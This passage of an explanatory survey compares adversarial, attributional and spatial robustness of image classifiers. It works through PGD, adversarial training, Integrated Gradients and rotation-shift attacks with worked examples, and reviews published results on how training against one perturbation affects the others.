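# How adversarial, attributional and spatial robustness of image classifiers relate to one another

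## What are adversarial, attributional and spatial robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "7" for a scanned digit or "horse" for a photograph. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that training fits to labelled examples. A classifier is robust if its behaviour stays much the same when the picture changes in ways that should not matter. Adversarial robustness means that it keeps the right label when every pixel can change by a small amount chosen to cause an error. Spatial robustness means that it keeps the label when the image is slightly shifted, rotated or warped. Attributional robustness means that the explanation for a label, usually a map of the pixels that contributed most to it, stays nearly the same under pixel noise that doesn't change the label.

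These lines of research began within a few years of each other. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that almost invisible pixel changes can make accurate networks misclassify images, and Fawzi and Frossard reported in 2015 that small rotations and translations can too. In 2017, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that small changes to an image can alter the explanation of a prediction without changing the predicted label.

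### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 brightness values. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Some papers use a brightness scale from 0 to 255 and others use one from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second.

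The classifier is a function f that turns this list, x, into one score per class, called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images whose predicted label is correct.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong an output is, usually the cross-entropy loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and y for the true label. The loss equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. During training, the computer calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each element of θ, and moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss. Holding θ fixed and calculating how the loss would respond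 to a small change in each pixel gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel. Attacks on labels use this gradient directly, and most attribution maps use the closely related gradient of a class score.

### Pixel noise, PGD and adversarial training

An attacker who may change pixels without limit can replace the image with another picture, so the definition of adversarial robustness has to include a limit. The most common one is the ℓ∞ budget, written ε. No pixel may change by more than ε, though all may change at once. The noise δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. With ε = 0.03, a pixel of brightness 0.50 may take any value from 0.47 to 0.53. Within these bounds, the attacker looks for the noise that maximizes the loss.

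A single step along the input gradient already gives a usable attack, the fast gradient sign method, which replaces x by x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a stronger version with many smaller steps, projected gradient descent or PGD:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. Suppose that ε is 0.03, α is 0.01, and three pixels of brightness 0.50 have input gradients of +2.1, −0.004 and +0.3. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so the new values are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51. The gradient can change as the image changes, so the computer recalculates it before the next step. If the gradient of the first pixel stays positive, that pixel reaches 0.53 after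 three steps. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. Ignoring the sizes of the gradients makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing a pixel with a weak gradient doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

Typical PGD settings are modest. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, ran 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, each time from a random starting point. PGD is a search, so its failure to find harmful noise does not prove that none exists. Computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, and no efficient general method is known, so Kamath and colleagues treat their measurements as upper bounds. Mądry and colleagues still trusted the search because of an experiment in which they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget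 for each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The same paper states adversarial training, the standard defence, as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and E is the average over images and their labels. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates θ on the altered images. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) reports the usual effect on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained network had 95.26% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a 40-step PGD attack, while an adversarially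 trained one had 87.32% and 44.07%.

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways that are easy to confuse. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that still receive the true label. The fooling rate is the share whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct, and some papers plot one minus this rate. If the network labels a deer as a frog both before and after the attack, the image lowers accuracy but doesn't add to the fooling rate.

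### Attribution maps

Ghorbani and colleagues motivate explanations with a medical example. When a classifier labels a tissue image malignant, the doctor wants to know which part of the image led to that output, perhaps to decide where to take a biopsy. An attribution map provides this information as a score for each pixel, which software usually displays as a heat map the same size as the image.

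The simplest saliency map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). For a given image and a class with score S, the map assigns each pixel i the value |∂S/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. These maps tend to look noisy, and they have a more basic defect called saturation.

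Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the defect with a network of one input: F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and the simple map assigns no importance to the only input there is, although that input raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients or IG, adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, normally a black image, to the actual image x:

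IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, α is the position along the path, from 0 to 1, not the step size of PGD. For the one-input network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient equals 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

That score equals the change in the output, and the match holds in general. The property has the name completeness:

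Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If a network assigns a probability of 0.90 to "horse" for a photograph and 0.02 for a black image, the pixel scores add up to 0.88. A pixel's score is negative if the pixel lowered the output. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however much it contributes to the shape of the object, because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

Many attribution maps can satisfy completeness, because any smooth path from the baseline to the image yields scores that add up correctly. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates this before replacing the straight path with another. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. IG credits the whole output to x₁, while a related method from the economics of cost-sharing gives each input half the credit. They call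 a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. An attribution map therefore depends on both the classifier and the attribution method, and robustness figures apply to that combination.

In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient calls. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points, then took absolute values and divided by their total so that each image's scores add up to 1. This puts all images on one scale, but the resulting map no longer satisfies completeness.

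### Attacking the explanation

The attribution attack keeps the pixel budget of adversarial robustness and changes the target. For a map I(x) and a measure D of the difference between two maps, Ghorbani and colleagues set the problem as

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

They solved it in three versions, each with its own D. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k highest-ranked pixels in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, since viewers tend to look there. The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region the attacker picks. Like PGD, the procedure repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient of D and clips to the budget. After 300 steps, it selects the image with the largest D from those produced along the way that still have the original label.

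The attack requires the gradient of a map that already consists of gradients. This involves second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a copy of the network that replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function, and then applied the resulting image to the original network. As a control, they added random noise of exactly ±ε to each pixel to separate the effect of a chosen perturbation from that of an arbitrary one.

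Attributional robustness is defined only for noise that leaves the classifier's label unchanged. When noise flips the label, a user should want a different map, because there is a different output to explain. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based maps, calls for maps that are insensitive to noise that doesn't alter the decision but change markedly when an attack does alter it. Because noise that changes the label is excluded, the set of permitted perturbations depends on the classifier.

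### Comparing two maps

Two numbers dominate the reporting. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored pixels that the maps before and after the attack have in common. Kendall's rank correlation, or Kendall's tau, compares the order of all pixels. An invented image of five pixels shows how they work:

| Pixel | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
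| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.10 | 4 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

With k = 2, the top pixels are A and B before the attack and D and A after it. The two sets share one of their two pixels, so the intersection is 50%. With k = 3 it is 67%, so an intersection percentage is hard to interpret without knowing k.

Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of pixels keep their order after the attack. Of the ten possible pairs, the attack reversed four (A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D) and left six as they were. Tau is the number of unchanged pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order, and unrelated orders give about 0. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead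 describes tau as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which for the five pixels would be 0.6. When there are no ties, the usual tau is twice that proportion minus 1, so the same pair of maps can look moderately similar or barely similar depending on the formula. That paper also reports cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

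Ghorbani and colleagues had used an older rank measure, Spearman's correlation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, switched to Kendall's tau because Spearman's correlation was too high on photographs of flowers and traffic signs, where the maps had visibly changed. For the top-k intersection, they set k to 100 for small images and to 1,000 for the flowers. The top-k intersection and Kendall's tau can give very different results. For one picture of a windflower, which an ordinarily trained network labelled correctly before and after the attack, the top-1000 intersection was 0.1%, a single pixel, while Kendall's tau was 0.26. Both measures compare pixels one at a time and ignore distance, so a peak that moves to the neighbouring pixel counts the same as one that moves across the image. Chen and colleagues also scored only the test images that the network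 classified correctly, so two networks with different clean accuracies are not scored on quite the same images.

### Shifts, rotations and warps

A budget on pixel values does not cover small movements, because moving an image by one pixel can change some of those values by the largest possible amount. If a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall on a black background, moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels along its left edge go from 1 to 0 and 20 along its right edge go from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is then 1, which is the maximum and more than thirty times a budget of 0.03, but a person sees the same stroke. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about straight-line distance, ℓ2. Spatial robustness therefore needs its own definition of which changes are allowed.

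The commonest description has three parameters, an angle θ and two shifts δu and δv. (The letter θ is the usual one for angles as well as for network parameters.) With the centre of the image as origin, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, move the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating an image by 30 degrees and then shifting it sideways by 3 pixels moves the point (10, 0) to about (11.66, 5). Since 11.66 is not a position on the pixel grid, the software has to interpolate by averaging the brightness of the four nearest pixels, with closer pixels weighted more. It also has to fill the corners that the rotation leaves empty, here with black. These choices alter the image slightly and differ between papers. Kamath and colleagues, for example, copy the nearest pixel instead of averaging four.

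Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their tests within this range include a single random transformation, the most harmful of ten random transformations (worst-of-10), and a grid search. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and the classifier fails if any of them causes an error. If a tenth of the permitted transformations of an image cause an error, one random transformation has a 10% chance of causing one, worst-of-10 has a 65% chance of finding one, and the grid search almost certainly finds one. For their ordinarily trained networks, the grid search cut accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

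Gradient steps like those of PGD are a poor way to find harmful rotations, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and the steps get stuck on minor ones. Exhaustive search is feasible because there are only three parameters, but it would be too slow to use during training. Engstrom and colleagues instead used worst-of-10, which samples ten transformations of each training image and updates the network on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The faster alternative, training augmentation, applies a single random transformation to each image.

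Xiao and colleagues use a different family of warps, called flow-based, in which every pixel has its own horizontal and vertical displacement. A 28 × 28 image therefore has 1,568 parameters instead of three, which is too many for grid search, so they optimise the displacements with gradients. To keep the result natural, they add a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels move differently. Shifting the whole image incurs no penalty, since all pixels move together, but the optimisation still finds mostly local warps. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, observed that these warps rearrange pixels in small regions, especially where colours change abruptly, and therefore call flow-based attacks local and rotation-translation attacks global. They also replaced the smoothness penalty with a cap on the size of the displacements, so robustness results for "flow" attacks in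 two papers may cover different sets of images.

### Invariance and equivariance

For random transformations, Kamath and colleagues use the rate of invariance. If r is a random rotation from a range such as ±60 degrees, the rate is

Pr( f(r(X)) = f(X) )

where f stands for the predicted label and the probability runs over both test images and rotations. It is the share of images whose label survives, right or wrong. They plot it for ranges from 0 up to ±180 degrees and call the curve an invariance profile.

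A high rate of invariance does not by itself make a classifier good, since a program that labels every picture "cat" has a rate of 100%. For an accurate classifier, however, the rate constrains accuracy on the rotated images. With a clean accuracy of 90% and a rate of invariance of 80%, accuracy after rotation must lie between 70% and 90%. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) also note in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* that the two measures are close when clean accuracy is high. At large angles the rate is an odd measure for some classes. For example, a handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, but a classifier that labels it 9 gets a lower rate.

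Invariance describes the final label. Equivariance describes what happens inside the network on the way there. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which outputs feature maps, grids of numbers recording where some pattern occurs. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call a layer Φ equivariant to a transformation T if

Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x)

This means that transforming the image and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then transforming its feature maps by a matching transformation T′. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. The same definition also covers non-geometric transformations, such as the colour changes in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023).

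Ordinary convolutional networks slide each small filter across the whole picture, so shifting the picture shifts the feature map by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges. Rotating the picture does not simply rotate the feature map, because the filter does not turn. Cohen and Welling solve this for right angles by applying every filter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When the image makes a quarter turn, the four resulting maps each make a quarter turn and exchange places in a fixed order. The inner layers keep this information about orientation because a layer that responded identically to a feature in any pose could not detect whether the features are correctly arranged. Later designs such as *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) use the same four rotations and add layers equivariant to changes of scale.

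An equivariant network is not necessarily an invariant classifier. A rotation by 17 degrees is not among the four rotations that the filters cover, and the final layers may not preserve the symmetry. Kamath and colleagues stress that both ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks need training augmentation to reach a high rate of invariance, though the equivariant ones need less. Equivariance is also a more natural requirement than invariance for attribution maps, since the map of a shifted horse should shift with the horse.

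### The definitions side by side

Adversarial and attributional robustness consider the same perturbations, but adversarial robustness requires the predicted label to stay the same, while attributional robustness requires the attribution map to stay similar. Spatial robustness also concerns the label, but it allows changes, such as rotations, that would exceed any reasonable pixel budget. It is also the only one of the three that researchers regularly measure as an average, so a comparison between random rotations and worst-case noise varies both the kind of change and how it is chosen.

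| | Adversarial robustness | Attributional robustness | Spatial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Pixel values, each by at most ε | Pixel values, each by at most ε | Pixel positions, by one rotation and shift for the whole image or by a separate displacement for each pixel |
| What must stay fixed | The correct label | The attribution map, under noise that leaves the predicted label unchanged | The label |
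| Average or worst case | Worst case | Worst case | Average for random transformations; worst case, or an approximation to it, for worst-of-10, grid search and flow-based warps |
| Usual measures | Accuracy under PGD, or one minus the fooling rate | Top-k intersection and Kendall's tau | Rate of invariance, or accuracy under attack |

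## Does training against pixel noise weaken spatial robustness?

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with pixel noise and usually lowers its clean accuracy. Several papers report that it also reduces spatial robustness. On shifted MNIST digits, this reduction can be large, and the small drop in clean accuracy cannot explain it. On photographs, the result depends on how researchers search for harmful rotations and on whether they count the predictions that are correct or the ones that stay the same after rotation.

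### Exhaustive search on digits and photographs

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues compared a network trained normally with one trained against PGD noise within an ℓ∞ bound. They tested both networks on the same range of rotations and shifts, first with one random transformation per image and then with a grid search. Their ImageNet experiments included no network trained against pixel noise.

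| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | One random rotation and shift | Grid search | Grid search as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| MNIST, against ℓ∞ noise | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ noise | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% | 7.5% |

The last column shows accuracy under grid search divided by clean accuracy. The grid includes zero shift with zero rotation, so any image that passes the search is also labelled correctly when unaltered. The ratio is therefore the share of correctly labelled images that the network still labels correctly under every transformation in the grid.

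On MNIST, adversarial training against pixel noise weakened spatial robustness. Accuracy under grid search fell from 26.0% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The error rate under random transformations doubled from about 6% to 12%.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training instead raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 6.0%, even though clean accuracy fell by more than twelve points. The adversarially trained network still failed on 94 images out of 100, so the training hardly helped in practice. Under a random transformation, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, much less than clean accuracy did.

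When Engstrom and colleagues searched over shifts and rotations separately, the MNIST loss appeared only for shifts. Adversarial training cut grid-search accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 34.1% for shifts, while accuracy for rotations rose slightly, from 71.0% to 72.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 59.0% for shifts and from 24.7% to 21.0% for rotations, but clean accuracy fell in about the same proportion. Among images classified correctly before any transformation, the share still classified correctly under every shift rose from 71% to 74%, and the share still classified correctly under every rotation stayed between 26% and 27%.

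One possible reason for the difference between the datasets is that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 includes random crops, which shift the picture slightly each time, while MNIST training does not. When Engstrom and colleagues left crops out of ordinary CIFAR-10 training, grid-search accuracy under shifts alone dropped from 66.2% to 46.1%, with clean accuracy at 90.3%. They did not train a network against pixel noise without crops, so their results don't show whether crops also prevent the kind of damage seen on MNIST. The usual pixel budget also differs, at 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST network is trained to withstand changes about ten times as large.

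Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely "orthogonal", meaning unrelated rather than opposed. As further evidence, they added PGD noise on top of random or grid-searched transformations and found that the losses of accuracy roughly added up. But this experiment tested combined attacks on networks that were already trained, so it cannot establish how training against one attack affects robustness to the other. The table is better evidence on that question, and "orthogonal" fits its CIFAR-10 rows much better than its MNIST rows.

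### A second test with other networks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, made the same comparison as a baseline for their work on joint training. They also enumerated rotations and shifts over the same range, but on 1,000 test images. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a pixel-noise budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). Clean accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 92.0%, so the loss of accuracy confounds this comparison less.

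Under rotations and shifts, the ordinary network kept 5.9% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 9.0%, a gap of about 31 images. The 9.0% is calculated from the adversarially trained network's 71.0% accuracy under pixel noise and its 40.0% average over the two attacks (2 × 40.0 − 71.0 = 9.0). As a share of clean accuracy, the figures are 6.2% and 9.8%. The direction and practical meaning are the same as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, since the adversarially trained network did better but both networks failed on at least nine images in ten.

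On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found no decline because their ordinary network, with 99.4% clean accuracy, already had 0.0% accuracy under rotations and shifts. The same calculation for the adversarially trained network, 2 × 45.8 − 91.4, gives 0.2%. The fall from 26.0% to 1.2% that Engstrom and colleagues found therefore depended on an ordinary network that had some worst-case robustness to begin with. Its architecture probably contributed to that robustness. Engstrom and colleagues had replaced the usual final layer with further convolutions and an average over all positions in the image, which makes the output less dependent on where the digit lies. Tramèr and Boneh used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

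*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) describes networks trained on pixel noise as "less robust in face of spatial attacks". Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network fits this description only in the sense that it is less robust to spatial attacks (9%) than to pixel noise (71%). Showing that adversarial training weakens spatial robustness requires a comparison with an ordinary network under the same spatial attack, and there the ordinary network scored lower, at 5.9%.

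### How a gradient attack reverses the result

Engstrom and colleagues also used two quicker attacks on the four networks. One was worst-of-10, and the other took 200 gradient steps on the angle and the shifts, with each step 1% of the permitted range.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
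| MNIST, against ℓ∞ noise | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ noise | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

Under the gradient attack, adversarial training appears to leave spatial robustness intact on MNIST and nearly halve it on CIFAR-10. Under the grid search, spatial robustness collapses on MNIST and rises slightly on CIFAR-10. The accuracy measured under each attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to it. Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all four networks.

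Minor peaks in the loss obstruct the gradient attack, and so do flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. MNIST images had fewer minor peaks but large flat areas. The rotation angles that caused errors on an ImageNet photograph did not form one continuous range. A classifier may fail at 5 degrees, succeed at 12 and fail again at 20.

The gradient attack skewed the comparison because it was not equally weak on both networks. On CIFAR-10, it fell short of the grid search by 60 points on the ordinary network but by only 27 on the adversarially trained one. Part of the apparent fall in spatial robustness therefore came from the attack getting better at finding harmful transformations. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss change more evenly as pixels change, so gradients lead more reliably to those transformations.

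### Local warps and whole-image movements

This problem is directly relevant to the experiments of Sun and colleagues, who used gradient attacks for both rotations and flow-based warps. They trained a series of networks on each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (photographs in 256 categories). Within each series, they strengthened the training attack by increasing the number of PGD steps. They then measured each network's accuracy under each spatial attack, counting only the images that the network classified correctly when unaltered. This removes most of the direct effect of lower clean accuracy.

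As training against pixel noise became stronger, accuracy under flow-based warps rose steadily on all three datasets. Accuracy under rotation and translation fluctuated but tended to fall. The paper also gives a score for each network, its accuracy averaged over four strengths of each attack:

| Dataset | Flow-based warps: ordinary → PGD-trained | Rotation and translation: ordinary → PGD-trained |
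|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.4% → 38.2% | 16.7% → 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% → 72.3% | 57.3% → 18.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 34.6% → 88.0% | 49.7% → 21.7% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 91.4% clean accuracy. For the PGD-trained networks, the authors plot the loss of clean accuracy without tabulating it.

The right-hand column may overstate the harm from adversarial training, which appears especially strong on photographs. The CIFAR-10 fall from 57.3% to 18.9% resembles the fall from 62.7% to 33.2% under Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack, which disappeared under grid search. The two attacks are not identical. Sun and colleagues adjusted a matrix of six numbers that also allows scaling and cropping, and they took at most 15 steps on CIFAR-10. They answer the concern about uneven loss surfaces by showing that the surface becomes much smoother when one attack optimises flow and rotation together.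 But they measured the trend with the rotation-translation attack alone, so the smoother surface is not evidence that those measurements are reliable. A grid search on the same networks would show how much of the decline is real.

The rise under flow-based warps is easier to believe, although it too comes from a gradient attack. *ADef* (2018) supports it with a different algorithm, which builds up a small deformation of the image over several iterations. The paper compares MNIST networks trained against PGD noise with a budget of 0.3 to copies trained against the algorithm's own deformations. The PGD-trained networks resisted those deformations better.

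Pixel noise and small warps should overlap somewhat. If a warp moves the image by a fifth of a pixel where neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1, interpolation changes the brightness there by only 0.02, which is within a noise budget of 0.03. At a sharp edge, where neighbours differ by 0.8, the same warp changes the brightness by 0.16, well over that budget. The overlap is therefore partial, and *ADef* reports that its deformations usually change pixels by far more than the common budgets allow. Sun and colleagues use saliency maps to offer another explanation, that pixel-noise training and flow-based training both make networks rely more on the outlines of objects.

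If the flow result holds, training against pixel noise protects against local warps but gives no comparable protection against movements of the whole image, so no single statement about "spatial robustness" can be right. The size of the change may matter as well as its type. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which included elastic warps among its attacks, concludes that researchers need to test a wide range of perturbation sizes to judge whether robustness to one attack carries over to another.

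### Larger budgets and random transformations

Kamath and colleagues tested such a range, using random transformations instead of worst-case ones. They trained networks with progressively larger ℓ∞ budgets and plotted the rate of invariance for rotations up to ±180 degrees, for shifts, and for both together. They used budgets from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1 on MNIST, and budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The *Supplementary Material* to their paper adds Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, with budgets up to 4/255 for one network and 8/255 for another.

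The rate of invariance fell as the training budget grew on all four datasets, with networks ranging from a small LeNet for digits to much deeper convolutional networks. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. This is the broadest evidence that training against pixel noise weakens spatial robustness, and the gradual decline makes it unlikely that one badly trained network produced the result. Weak attacks are not a concern either, because random transformations involve no search.

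The effect is smaller when measured by accuracy on rotated images. Kamath and colleagues report accuracy after a random rotation of up to ±180 degrees for some of their networks. The last column below shows that accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after random rotation | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 37% |
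| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | PGD | 80.1% | 33.1% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | ordinary | 94.4% | 35.4% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PGD | 83.7% | 33.5% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | ordinary | 74.9% | 20.3% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | PGD | 56.3% | 19.4% | 35% |

Adversarial training raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD noise of 8/255 from about 0% to 44.9%. It lowered accuracy on rotated images by 0.9 points, about the size of the variation between training runs (0.5 points for the ordinary network and 0.8 for the adversarially trained one). For the two ResNet18 pairs, accuracy on rotated images fell by 1.9 and 0.8 points, while clean accuracy fell by 10.7 and 18.7. Relative to clean accuracy, all three adversarially trained networks did better on rotated images than their ordinary counterparts.

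Invariance can fall while accuracy on rotated images hardly moves, because the rate of invariance also counts wrong labels. If a network calls an upright deer a frog and a rotated one a horse, the image lowers the rate of invariance but has no effect on accuracy after rotation. In general,

rate of invariance = accuracy after rotation + share wrong before and unchanged after − share wrong before and right after

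The two measures can therefore differ by at most the clean error rate. For the ordinary VGG16 network, that rate is 7.1%, so its rate of invariance for ±180 degrees is between 26.9% and 41.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the clean error rate is 19.9%, so its rate of invariance is between 13.2% and 53.0%. The accuracy table is compatible with the plotted decline in invariance but doesn't confirm that decline.

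Kamath and colleagues defend their choice of invariance as the measure in the *Supplementary Material*, where accuracy curves for one series of CIFAR-10 networks lead them to the same conclusion. They prefer invariance because all its curves start at 100%, which makes networks easier to compare. This is an advantage, since accuracy curves start at each network's clean accuracy, and one curve may be lower only because that network's clean accuracy is lower. But the two measures are close only when clean accuracy is high, and the adversarially trained networks reach just 80% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

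An average over the full circle also hides what happens at small angles, which matter most in practice. The adversarially trained VGG16 is 12.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one on upright images, but only 0.9 points less accurate on average over all rotations. A 12.8-point gap at rotations of up to 13 degrees either way would account for that whole average difference. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment with a different CIFAR-10 network, the gap was 12.5 points (75.4% against 62.9%) under random rotations of up to 30 degrees. If VGG16 behaves similarly, the adversarially trained network is less accurate at small angles by about as much as on upright images, and must be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one at some larger angles.

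### Transformers and pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are convolutional, and most are small by current standards. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) evaluates 55 ImageNet models, including newer designs such as transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and learn which patches to combine. Within the same architecture, it reports a trade-off between adversarial robustness and what it calls natural robustness. It also finds that adversarial training works especially well on transformers, and that pretraining on more data or without labels improves natural robustness considerably.

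Natural robustness in that study means accuracy on corrupted images and on images from a different distribution than the training set. This measure does not isolate rotations or shifts, so the trade-off is at most indirect evidence about spatial robustness. Pretraining could still affect the result of a direct test. Grid search left the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with 3% to 6% accuracy, too little for adversarial training to reduce by much. A large pretrained model that withstands more rotations and shifts before adversarial training would have more accuracy to lose, as the ordinary MNIST network did.

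## Does insensitivity to shifts and rotations make pixel attacks easier?

A classifier that ignores shifts and rotations, through training or by design, may be easier to fool with pixel attacks. Kamath and colleagues found this in networks trained on increasingly large rotations and shifts, and *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proved it for a simple type of classifier. In contrast, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports that rotation-equivariant networks withstand pixel attacks without adversarial training, but its attacks are too limited to settle the matter, and the reported gain is hard to reconcile with other experiments.

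### Training on larger and larger rotations

Kamath and colleagues trained seven copies of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, each with random rotations up to a different limit: 0, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees in either direction. They then attacked upright test images with PGD and counted how many kept their predicted label. They repeated the experiment with a rotation-equivariant version of the network, with shifts of up to half the image width, and with rotations and shifts combined.

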